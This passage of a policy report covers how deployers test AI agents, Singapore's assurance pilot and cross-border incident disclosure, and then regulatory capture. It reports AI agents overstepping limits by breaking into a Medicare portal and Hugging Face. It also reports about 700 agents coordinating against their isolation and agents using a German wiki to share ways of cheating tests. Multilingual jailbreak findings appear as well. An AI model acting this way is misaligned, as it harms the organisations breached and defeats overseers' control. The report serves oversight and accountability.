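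The bank has blind spots too. It can't see the training data, so it doesn't know whether that data included any Kenyan banking documents or the questions from a public test. It can't examine the model's inner workings to find out why it gave a strange answer. It may not know when the model changes, because a developer can update the model or the filters around it without changing the name customers see. Many developers offer fixed versions but eventually retire them.

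If wrong answers suddenly double, the cause could be a new version of the model, a mistake in the bank's documents or a different mix of customers. The bank can narrow this down by asking the agent the same 200 questions every week. If the score drops sharply when neither the bank nor the software firm has changed anything, they have good reason to call the developer.

### Testing a system instead of a model

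Singapore AISI, a member of the Network, has written a guide to this kind of testing, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). An AI system is the finished product, which includes the model, the documents it searches, its filters and its tools. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service agent might invent a refund policy and, if it has access to accounts, could then pay the wrong refund.

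For the Nairobi bank, the division might look like this:

| Risk | What the developer might test | What only a test of the finished agent can show |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | Whether the model refuses to write a scam message | Whether the agent still refuses when a customer mixes Kiswahili and English |
| Invented facts | General knowledge | Whether it makes up a fee |
| Hidden instructions | Standard attacks in files and web pages | Whether text in a payment reference can change what it does |
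| Leaks | Whether the model repeats private data from its training | Whether one customer can get another's balance |
| Wrong actions | Use of imitation tools | Whether it blocks the right card |
| Handover | Probably nothing | Whether a person takes over when a customer reports a theft |

The Singapore institute advises evaluators to test the system with the same filters, memory and tools that its users have, but not on live accounts. Evaluators should check how an agent did a task as well as the outcome, and compare what it did with what it claims to have done. If the agent tells a customer that it has blocked a card, the evaluator should check the card's record.

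An agent can complete a task correctly and still make a mistake along the way. Singapore and South Korea tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as office work and customer service. According to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents sometimes completed the task but mishandled data. The bank's agent could likewise prepare the right transfer but include another customer's account number in its message.

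Few of these systems have an official pass mark. Singapore AISI suggests listing failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, then fixing and retesting until they stop. The bank's list would include showing a customer someone else's balance. For less serious mistakes, the bank could compare the agent with its previous version or with human staff.

Results from such specific tests are hard to compare, because two banks with different refund rules need different questions. The institute lists this as an unsolved problem. A single bank also can't tell whether a failure comes from the model or from its own set-up. If five banks with different software see the same failure in Kiswahili, the model is the likely cause, so there is a good case for pooling their findings.

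### What the bank could give an international exercise

In the Network's third joint exercise, the two agents tested passed 51% and 20% of the 156 Kiswahili tasks. But Seah and colleagues used a simple set-up with few safeguards, because the institutes wanted to expose basic faults. A deployer such as a bank could add evidence about how finished products perform with filters, real tools and real customers.

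Its most useful contribution would be failure rates with denominators, meaning the number of failures and the number of conversations they came from. The figures in this table are invented:

| One month at the bank | Kiswahili | English |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4,000 | 36,000 |
| Complaints about wrong answers | 9 | 90 |
| Conversations that staff checked, chosen at random | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong answers they found | 24 (6%) | 8 (2%) |
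| Transfers the agent prepared | 150 | 1,400 |
| Wrong transfers that staff stopped | 3 | 4 |

The agent draws about one complaint for every 400 conversations in both languages, but the random check shows that it gives wrong answers three times as often in Kiswahili, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The check also suggests that about 240 Kiswahili conversations that month contained a wrong answer. Only nine of those customers complained, and the rest may not have noticed the error.

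Denominators also show how much confidence a result deserves. In the joint exercise, the better agent resisted hidden instructions in 100% of the Kiswahili fraud tasks that contained them, but there were only 13 such tasks. An agent that followed such instructions a fifth of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

The stopped transfers in the last row are near misses, which cause no harm and so rarely appear in complaints or news reports. They show what the agent would do without a human check, which matters to any other bank thinking of removing its own.

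Native speakers could improve the scoring. Seah and colleagues report that two AI judges disagreed with Kenya's annotators on about 38% and 42% of the Kiswahili tasks. One of the agents replied in the customer's language only 74% of the time and often slipped into English. The bank's call-centre staff could judge whether a customer would understand such an answer. Because they may want their employer's agent to do well, someone else should choose the sample and rescore part of it.

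The bank could also turn real conversations into test cases, but deleting the names isn't enough to anonymize them. A question about a late school-fee payment in a small town might still identify a family. Staff could keep the feature that confused the agent and invent everything else. Developers that promised in New Delhi to test in neglected languages could then use these realistic cases.

The bank should ask for something in return. Adan and colleagues found in 12 African evaluation projects that contributing to a test didn't by itself give contributors authority over it, and the same was true in the joint exercises. At a minimum, the bank should get results that name each model and the means to rerun its own cases after an update.

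### Singapore pairs deployers with testers

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's digital regulator, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test companies' AI systems. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The foundation required each application to be in use or intended for use, and each tester to be independent of the companies that built or deployed the application.

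Twelve of the applications served companies' own staff and five served outside users. Most deployers wanted to know about accuracy, compliance with their industry's rules, or harmful content. The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to check for harmful content. No deployer had suitable test data ready, so people had to write it.

Secrecy made testing harder at UOB, a Singaporean bank whose staff use a chatbot that answers questions using companies' public documents. The bank wouldn't share its exact instructions to the chatbot or its real questions, so the consulting firm PwC tested a mock-up with similar questions about ten companies and wrote the correct answers itself. AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) describes the results as only a proxy for the real tool's performance.

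Standard Chartered shared more about a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. It gave PwC the tool's instructions and 20 invented customer profiles, each with two draft emails. PwC turned the instructions into a checklist, with items such as whether an email made promises about investments. This is a good model for the Nairobi bank because Standard Chartered shared no real customer data. But AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) omits the findings, which are confidential.

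Other tests exposed weaknesses in particular languages. The security firm Vulcan tried more than 800 attacks in English and as many in Chinese on a manufacturer's internal chatbot. AI Verify Foundation's *Multilingual Internal Knowledge Bot* (2025) reports that the attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in Chinese. In one case, the chatbot refused to reveal confidential sales commissions in English but disclosed them in Chinese.

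The closest parallel to the Nairobi bank comes from the pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, has an assistant called Jingjai that answers employees' questions about insurance and benefits. Vulcan ran 1,276 attacks on it in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* describes several findings:

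- Attacks worked slightly more often in Thai than in English.
- They worked less often in Romanised Thai, but only because Jingjai didn't fully understand it.
- Jingjai named shares to buy when asked in Thai, although the bank had designed it not to give advice.
- It handled famous sensitive subjects well, such as insults to the monarchy, but was biased against people from rural Thailand.

A test translated from English would probably have missed the last problem.

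By May 2026, the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The total seems to include the pilot's 17, since the latest group added 13. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the foundation also planned to start accrediting testing firms in the third quarter of 2026. The Singapore institute's guide uses the pilot and the Sandbox as practical examples, so the companies' experience has also reached the Network.

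This looks substantive for the deployers, who let outsiders attack products they use and learned about faults they could fix. The public has learned much less. Participants publish a description of the test, but under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, the results stay between the deployer and the tester, and a company can choose not to involve a regulator.

As a result, readers can't tell whether "slightly more often" in Thai means 11% against 10% or 40% against 35%. Vulcan had 319 different attacks in each form of language, so a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance. None of the four case studies reports that a launch was delayed or a product withdrawn because of a bad result.

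Banks have a reason for this secrecy. A published success rate could attract criminals, and fewer companies would volunteer if they had to publish their failures. But the foundation could pool the figures from all 30 applications and publish failure rates by language and type of attack without naming anyone. That would be a very small burden on the deployers and would help banks that can't afford their own tests.

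### Information up and down the chain

A deployer needs facts that only the developer has. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that want to build those models into their own systems, though many open-source models are exempt. Developers must keep this documentation up to date, and it must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data, among other things.

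The documentation the Act requires should give the recipient a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, but the Act's minimum list doesn't include test results. A developer could describe its model's input formats in detail and never mention how often it fails in Kiswahili. The Act also directs the documentation to the software firm that builds the system, so the bank may have to ask that firm for it. A Kenyan firm that sells only in Kenya probably can't insist on receiving it.

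The Nairobi bank and its software firm would need at least:

- the exact version of the model, and notice before it changes
- test results in Kiswahili, or an admission that there are none
- known failures and any workarounds
- a description of the filters that the developer applies by default

Deployers also need to tell developers about faults. Suppose a bank uses a model whose crime filter blocks any message that mentions stealing, so customers can't report a stolen card. The developer might see only that the filter is blocking more messages about crime, which looks like success, but the bank knows that these customers needed help. A useful fault report would give the model version, an anonymised example, the answer the bank expected and how often the problem occurs.

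Developers need to reply to such reports, even briefly, or deployers will stop sending them. Serious incidents may also trigger a formal duty to notify an authority, but most faults of this kind will not.

### What large buyers can demand

A bank in Nairobi can't dictate terms to a frontier developer. A government or an international bank has more influence, because it can make evidence a condition of a large contract. It could ask for test results in the languages its customers speak, 30 days' notice of changes to the model, the right to test the model and share the findings, and a deadline for answering fault reports. Once a developer has done this for one large customer, it can offer the same to smaller ones at little extra cost.

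The US government has used its buying power in a limited way. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask language model vendors for an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar document, and a way for users to report bad answers. The aim was to keep politically biased models out of government. Large developers already publish most of these documents, so agencies probably learned little about how a model would perform in their work.

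It is harder to find a public case of a buyer rejecting a model because the developer wouldn't supply evidence. Such rejections may still happen, since companies negotiate contracts in private. A buyer that wanted to influence the whole market could publish its standard questions and the number of suppliers that answered them.

Bogen and colleagues hope that business customers will use the Hiroshima reports to compare suppliers, but the first reports were too different from one another for that. Buyers could help by asking suppliers to put specific figures in their next report, because a supplier asked only for a certificate will provide only that. If a buyer asks how often the agent paid the wrong person, the supplier will either give a number or fail to answer, which is also informative.

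### How deployers can take part without contributing

A deployer can present a membership or a logo as if it were a test result. The AI Verify Foundation had about 200 member organisations when its pilot ended, according to its *What's next?*, but only 17 deployers had put an application through the pilot. Even a company that took part can advertise its participation without disclosing how its product scored. A customer should ask which version the tester examined, what the tester found and what the company changed.

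Companies can also avoid a question by answering "not applicable". Several organisations gave this answer to more than one question in their first Hiroshima reports. A bank can fairly give it when asked about training models. But when asked how it tests its AI, the bank should explain how it checks the finished agent, which model it bought and what evidence it received from the supplier. If it has no evidence, that is worth reporting too.

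A developer's system card is not enough on its own, though relying on it entirely is perhaps the most tempting shortcut for a deployer. In the joint exercise, the developer of the better agent's model claimed that it was multilingual but didn't list any languages. The model failed about half of the Kiswahili tasks. The other developer listed the languages its model supported, and Kiswahili wasn't among them. That model failed four-fifths of the tasks, but a careful buyer had a warning. Even an honest system card can't cover the documents, tools and rules that a bank adds later.

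### Can small firms afford this?

Testing takes a lot of work. UOB and PwC spent about 600 hours on their test, and Standard Chartered and PwC spent about 620, or roughly 15 weeks of full-time work for one person each. Standard Chartered's test used only a few hundred dollars' worth of AI, so cheaper models won't lower the total cost much. Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complained to the AI Verify Foundation of "too much headache over the cost and complexity", particularly for companies without AI expertise or large security budgets. Testing may cost small African firms even more. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of languages with little training data pay more for each useful answer.

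A ten-person company can't reasonably be expected to pay for 600 hours of testing, but Jingjai's test was much lighter. It took fewer than three people from Vulcan about two weeks and two people from the bank's technology arm about four weeks. France's institute recommends working out which decision a test will inform and starting small, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute.

If a Kiswahili speaker reads 60 randomly chosen conversations and finds no serious errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. A 5% error rate may be acceptable for an agent that only gives out branch opening hours, but it is far too high for one that moves money. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a serious error.

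Companies can also share the work of testing. The software firm could test the parts that all its clients use, leaving each bank to test its own rules and documents. Kenyan banks could pay jointly for a set of Kiswahili test cases, perhaps through a trade association. Governments can help with the cost, and Singapore has been working towards paying part of the testers' fees for companies in its Sandbox. Banks that share tests will all miss the same faults, so each would still need to read some of its own conversations.

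A firm that can't afford even this can give its agent less to do. The Nairobi bank's agent could explain how to make a transfer but leave the transfer itself to the customer or a member of staff.

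## Disclosing incidents across borders

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or enters a system without permission, and a near miss is an event that would have become an incident if nothing had stopped it. The bank in Nairobi can collect its agent's small mistakes for months before reporting them. But if the agent starts sending customers' money to strangers, other banks that use the same model need to know within days.

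Whether a company discloses incidents is a better test of its participation than whether it signs pledges. Disclosure is far riskier than signing a pledge, because it can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and a summons from a parliament. It is also urgent, because the victim needs time to fix the vulnerability before someone else exploits it. Outsiders can check part of the company's account against the victims' own logs.

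They can only check part of it, though. At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that one break-in by OpenAI's agents might never have become known if the company hadn't reported it. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that hides an incident nobody noticed from one that has had none.

Counting disclosures is a poor way to compare companies, because companies that search harder find more incidents to disclose. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more cases.

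### Six steps of a useful disclosure

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Detection | Records of what agents do outside the company's own systems, and people or software that review them |
| Notice to those affected | A message to someone who will read it, with enough detail to close the hole |
| Notice to authorities | Knowing which agency to call in each country |
| Public account | Dates, the systems involved, the harm, and what the company doesn't know yet |
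| Independent investigation | Preserved records, and outsiders who choose what to examine |
| Change in practice | A specific change, and later evidence that it works |

The two notices should usually go out before the company fully understands what happened. The public account can wait until the victim has fixed the weakness.

### The Medicare portal and Hugging Face

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems during internal tests.

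| | Medicare statistics portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 18 June | 11–13 July |
| Who detected it | OpenAI, by 12 August | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Notice to the victim | 10 September, by email | The victim already knew |
| First public account | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| OpenAI's public account | Apology on 29 September | Blog post on 21 July, technical report on 26 August |
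| Investigation | Australian government agencies; recommendations on 10 November | METR and Redwood Research; report on 26 August |

In the Australian case, an agent looking up figures on public medicine spending got into a portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

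OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity begun after the Hugging Face attack. It then took 29 days to tell Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

The email went to an address where the public reports security flaws. It said an OpenAI model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions, which a busy analyst could easily have taken for a routine tip. But it also described what the model had read, and OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

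Services Australia's security staff found the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the incident until 19 September. The government was responsible for much of that nine-day delay, although OpenAI could have shortened it by calling the country's cybersecurity agency.

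At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised and admitted that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time. Kwon said this had let the company alert the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. New South Wales could confirm or dispute that figure, so it is better evidence than a promise to improve.

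The Hugging Face disclosure was much faster. Hugging Face warned the public on 16 July that a breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and admitted responsibility the next day.

One explanation for the difference is that Hugging Face had already gone public and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting, whereas nobody was looking in Australia. A kinder explanation, which may also be true, is that OpenAI was investigating a single known attack in July but sorting through billions of past runs in August.

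The slower disclosure, to Services Australia, also did more for the victim in one respect. Services Australia learned of both the break-in and the flaw from OpenAI, whereas Hugging Face already knew that someone had broken in. The late email was therefore substantive by the test of additionality, though it would have been better if OpenAI had sent it in August.

OpenAI's technical report also disclosed earlier warning signs. Agents had begun to communicate with one another in unexpected ways in May, and had caused an outage in OpenAI's internal software in early July. If the company had shared the first sign in May, other developers could have looked for the same behaviour in their own tests.

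### Two investigations with different limits

Two METR employees and a Redwood contractor wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reported that roughly 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to coordinate (summarised in InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved*, 2026). Two weeks after the report came out, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited it in a letter to OpenAI about its rogue agents.

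However, OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the investigators could examine only about a week around the breach. Their remit excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared this to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage.

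In Australia, the government commissioned the review, so OpenAI couldn't narrow its scope. But one of the agencies that carried it out was Services Australia, whose own handling of the email was part of the incident. The government published 18 recommendations but kept the findings secret, apparently for national security reasons. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the report showed that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections", but outsiders can't check that claim without reading the report. The public learned about the nine-day delay only from the documents tabled later in November.

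A government can choose to publish its findings, and a company can let investigators follow the evidence for longer than a fixed week. Many countries have a permanent air accident investigator with legal power to demand records. A similar investigator for AI incidents wouldn't need the company's permission to publish its findings or to keep investigating.

### The episode OpenAI didn't disclose

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had taken over parts of DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. Nightingale, the safety research group, counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents over about two months. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with apparent ties to OpenAI came to the site, which suggested to the researchers that the company had found out.

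OpenAI confirmed the episode in September, after Reuters reported it. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than denying that executives had.

OpenAI said it had stayed silent because it didn't consider the episode a security incident and thought it resembled behaviour it had already disclosed, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company also argued that the industry had no "clear standard" for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that developers or users didn't intend.

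The second reason has some merit. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that existing American transparency laws wouldn't cover these events. But OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to write to the wiki's moderators, who were deleting the agents' pages in June. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer.

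On 16 September, the company published its own standard, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected behaviour. Any employee can flag a possible case. Safety staff then decide whether OpenAI should disclose it and place it on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes as follows:

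- Ready for disclosure: OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- Minor investigation: it aims to publish within 12 business days.
- Larger investigation: it sets no fixed time.

This pledge is more specific than most, and anyone can check it by counting business days if OpenAI publishes the date an employee flagged the case. OpenAI also intends to publish before it has fully explained or fixed a problem. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

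The weakness is that the most serious cases have no deadline. According to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, the Hugging Face attack would have been on the third track, which is intended for complex cases, particularly those that affect outsiders. OpenAI's own staff also decide which cases to publish, and outsiders can't see the ones they reject. OpenAI had already emailed Services Australia about the Medicare portal when it released its six reports, but the public heard nothing about that for another eight days. OpenAI did warn that the six weren't a complete list.

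### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic made its main disclosure itself on 30 July, announcing that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency and other outlets covered the news the next day. The Hugging Face attack shortly before had prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

At the Australian hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. He also said it would notify Australia of any such activity "within a matter of days, or sooner". The first statement is useful because it gives the scale of the search, but no outsider has confirmed the result.

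The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as companies that reported similar incidents months after they happened. Google isn't listed. It may have had no such incidents, or it may not have found or disclosed them. A statement like Orr's, with the number of records searched and the period they cover, would help outsiders tell which.

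Of these companies, OpenAI has the worst record of acknowledging incidents only after outsiders have reported them. It did this with the wiki and with an intrusion into RubyGems, a collection of software packages. But it has also disclosed more than its rivals since September, and its notices to over 100 organisations probably include many cases that no journalist would have found.

### Who receives a report

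A company that wants to report an incident abroad has several channels, but most of them lead to only one audience.

| Channel | Who receives the report | How fast | Who else sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD common reporting framework | Any authority or database that adopts the format | No deadline | Depends on the recipient |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The public doesn't see it automatically |
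| Frontier Model Forum | Other member companies | No public deadline | Usually nobody |
| US–China channel | The other government | No deadline announced | No public reports announced |
| OpenAI's own framework | The public | 6 or 12 business days, or no limit | Everyone |

The OECD's framework, published in 2025, is a shared form for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 items include what happened, when, which system was involved and who was harmed. Using the form is voluntary, and filling it in doesn't send a report to anyone. It would be valuable if governments adopted the same items, because a company could then send one report to authorities in Canberra, Brussels and Nairobi, and all three could compare it with earlier cases.

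The EU imposes the strongest reporting duty. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If a five-day limit had started on 12 August in the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August.

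The EU's duty probably wouldn't have covered that case, even in Europe. Reading aggregate statistics may not be serious enough, and lawyers could argue about whether the duty covers unreleased models, like the one that entered the Medicare portal. Reports also don't automatically reach the public. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report about the German wiki but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline or filed the report only after Reuters had called.

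In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. If one developer's agents start using outside websites to coordinate, its competitors can check for the same problem the same week. Companies may also speak more freely to fellow engineers than to regulators. But developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and DeepSeek, don't get the warning, and neither does the website's owner. Outsiders don't see the exchanges, so a company can't expect much credit for taking part unless the Forum at least publishes how many warnings its members sent and how quickly.

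The US–China channel, which Washington announced in September 2026 after a summit between the two presidents, connects only those two governments, so it would not help countries such as Kenya or Australia. Its most obvious use is to prevent dangerous misunderstandings. For example, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's website during a test, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. Washington could explain the mistake only if the company had already reported it, so the channel depends on how quickly developers report incidents to their own governments.

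None of these channels reliably gets a warning from a developer to the right person in an affected country. Australia's AI Safety Institute belongs to the Network, yet it learned about the Medicare incident from its own government, nine days after OpenAI's email. Governments could cheaply fix part of this problem if each published one phone number that someone answers day and night. The Network could keep the list for its ten members and invite other countries to join.

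### Reasons for delay

OpenAI said it took 29 days mainly because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It is reasonable to worry about reporting incidents before checking them. Marles said in September that the agents' contact with three other Australian websites appeared to be "entirely normal", so a company that sent an alert for every contact would raise so many false alarms that the real incidents would be hard to spot.

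Staged notice is the usual answer. The company sends a short warning as soon as it has good reason to suspect a break-in, and adds details as it learns them. A first message to Services Australia could have read like this (the text is invented):

> On 18 June, one of our AI agents entered your statistics portal without permission. We found this yesterday and don't yet know everything it read. Please keep your logs from that day and consider taking the portal offline. Our engineer is available at this number at any hour. We will write again within three days.

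OpenAI has accepted this argument. Kwon told the hearing, "It is better to inform, even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Security is a good reason to delay publishing an account of an incident, because criminals could use the details before the victim has fixed the flaw. But it is also a reason to warn the victim privately and quickly. The Medicare portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the break-in, and anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it.

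Governments sometimes want secrecy too. Services Australia's chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the incident without mutual consent. A few days of silence made sense while his staff checked the logs, but an agreement with no end date could let a company and an embarrassed agency keep an incident from the public indefinitely. They could instead agree at the start to publish within, say, 14 days of fixing the flaw.

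Legal exposure is harder to deal with, because an early report may become evidence against the company that wrote it. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that one of the 18 recommendations is to explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses. These would follow Australia's existing "limited use" rule, which generally stops regulators from using what a company tells the cyber agencies about an attack as evidence against it. Another recommendation could increase developers' legal exposure, because it is to consider a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model.

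Incident reporting and prosecution can work together if the law stops prosecutors from using a company's report against it but lets them build a case from other evidence. A company that reported within the deadline would also face a lower penalty than one that hid the incident. If the penalty were the same, a company that thought nobody else would notice a break-in would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Near misses need the most protection when reported, since nobody outside the company is likely to discover them.

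OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents. Legislation is due in 2027, but the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Unless the law defines "rapidly" in hours or days, a company could still spend 29 days checking its facts and argue that it had complied.

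## Company influence on the rules, and when promises become law

When Australia drafts its law on reporting AI incidents, officials will have to decide how many days a developer needs to confirm that one of its agents broke into a computer system. OpenAI knows more about this than almost anyone, because it has searched its own records for such cases. It would also be among the first to pay a penalty if the deadline were short.

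Whenever governments write rules for AI, companies know things that regulators don't, but they also have a stake in the result. A contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* argued in April 2026 that excluding industry "sets the table for ignorant policy". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, points out that the dominant technology companies that supply the expertise "are not disinterested".

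### When influence becomes capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. An outcome must meet both conditions to count as capture. If a developer shows officials that a full incident report takes four days to prepare, and they extend the deadline from two days to five, the law may be better for it. If the developer persuades them to exempt internal tests, that is capture, because the public loses oversight of the kind of testing in which OpenAI's agents got loose.

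Capture is hard to prove, partly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. A rule that matches a company's wishes doesn't prove capture, since officials may have reached the same view on their own.

The researchers interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States. They included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each looked at a list of ways to influence policy and picked out the ones that mattered most:

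| Route of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Prestige of company experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees were worried about weak rules or none, and most didn't think that companies had already captured American policy. Only three discussed anything like the popular account of capture, in which large companies ask for strict rules to keep out small rivals. The sample is small and leaves out the people who do the lobbying, so the counts reflect what informed observers believed in early 2024 and can't be used to measure how much any route of influence changed a law.

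A newer study makes much stronger claims. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, list 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. But they chose a quarter of the articles from a collection about capture, and some of their mechanisms, such as disregarding copyright law, are a different kind of misconduct. Two researchers read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they identified none of the same mechanisms until they discussed the article. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics but, as Birhane and colleagues say, it doesn't measure how much capture there is.

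### From the agenda to the final text

Companies can shape a rule before anyone starts to write it. One think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation. Lawmakers who start from these documents will ask good questions about biological weapons but may never get to police use of AI, which one of the interviewed researchers said was being ignored.

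When a government asks for comments, companies can submit evidence, and some scholars fear they will overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support for the fear.

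That finding is reassuring about one channel, but a citation count can't measure the value of a developer's unpublished test result, and the study doesn't cover private meetings. Wei and colleagues cite 2023 figures in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI and accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission. They add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

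Funding research works more slowly. University laboratories often can't afford the computing power to study large models, so they depend on companies for it and may drift towards questions that companies find useful. A company can also support people who already agree with it, as a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, without having to change anyone's mind.

Companies also hire people who know how laws are made. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the developer Mistral. Two interviewees separately brought up his lobbying for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Public bodies also appoint people from companies. In September 2026, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's appointment of an AI envoy, Mr Snabe, who sits on several company boards.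 Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* quotes a campaigner who says Mr Snabe owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies.

Finally, companies can lobby to weaken or postpone a binding rule. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that large technology companies largely kept strict requirements for general-purpose models out of the AI Act. The EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, the ones a hospital or employer might use, to December 2027 and August 2028. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals for these and other changes with what industry had asked for. A match suggests that lobbying had an effect, but comparing the text before and after companies made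 their requests would give stronger evidence, and we can do that in one case.

### How the EU's code was written

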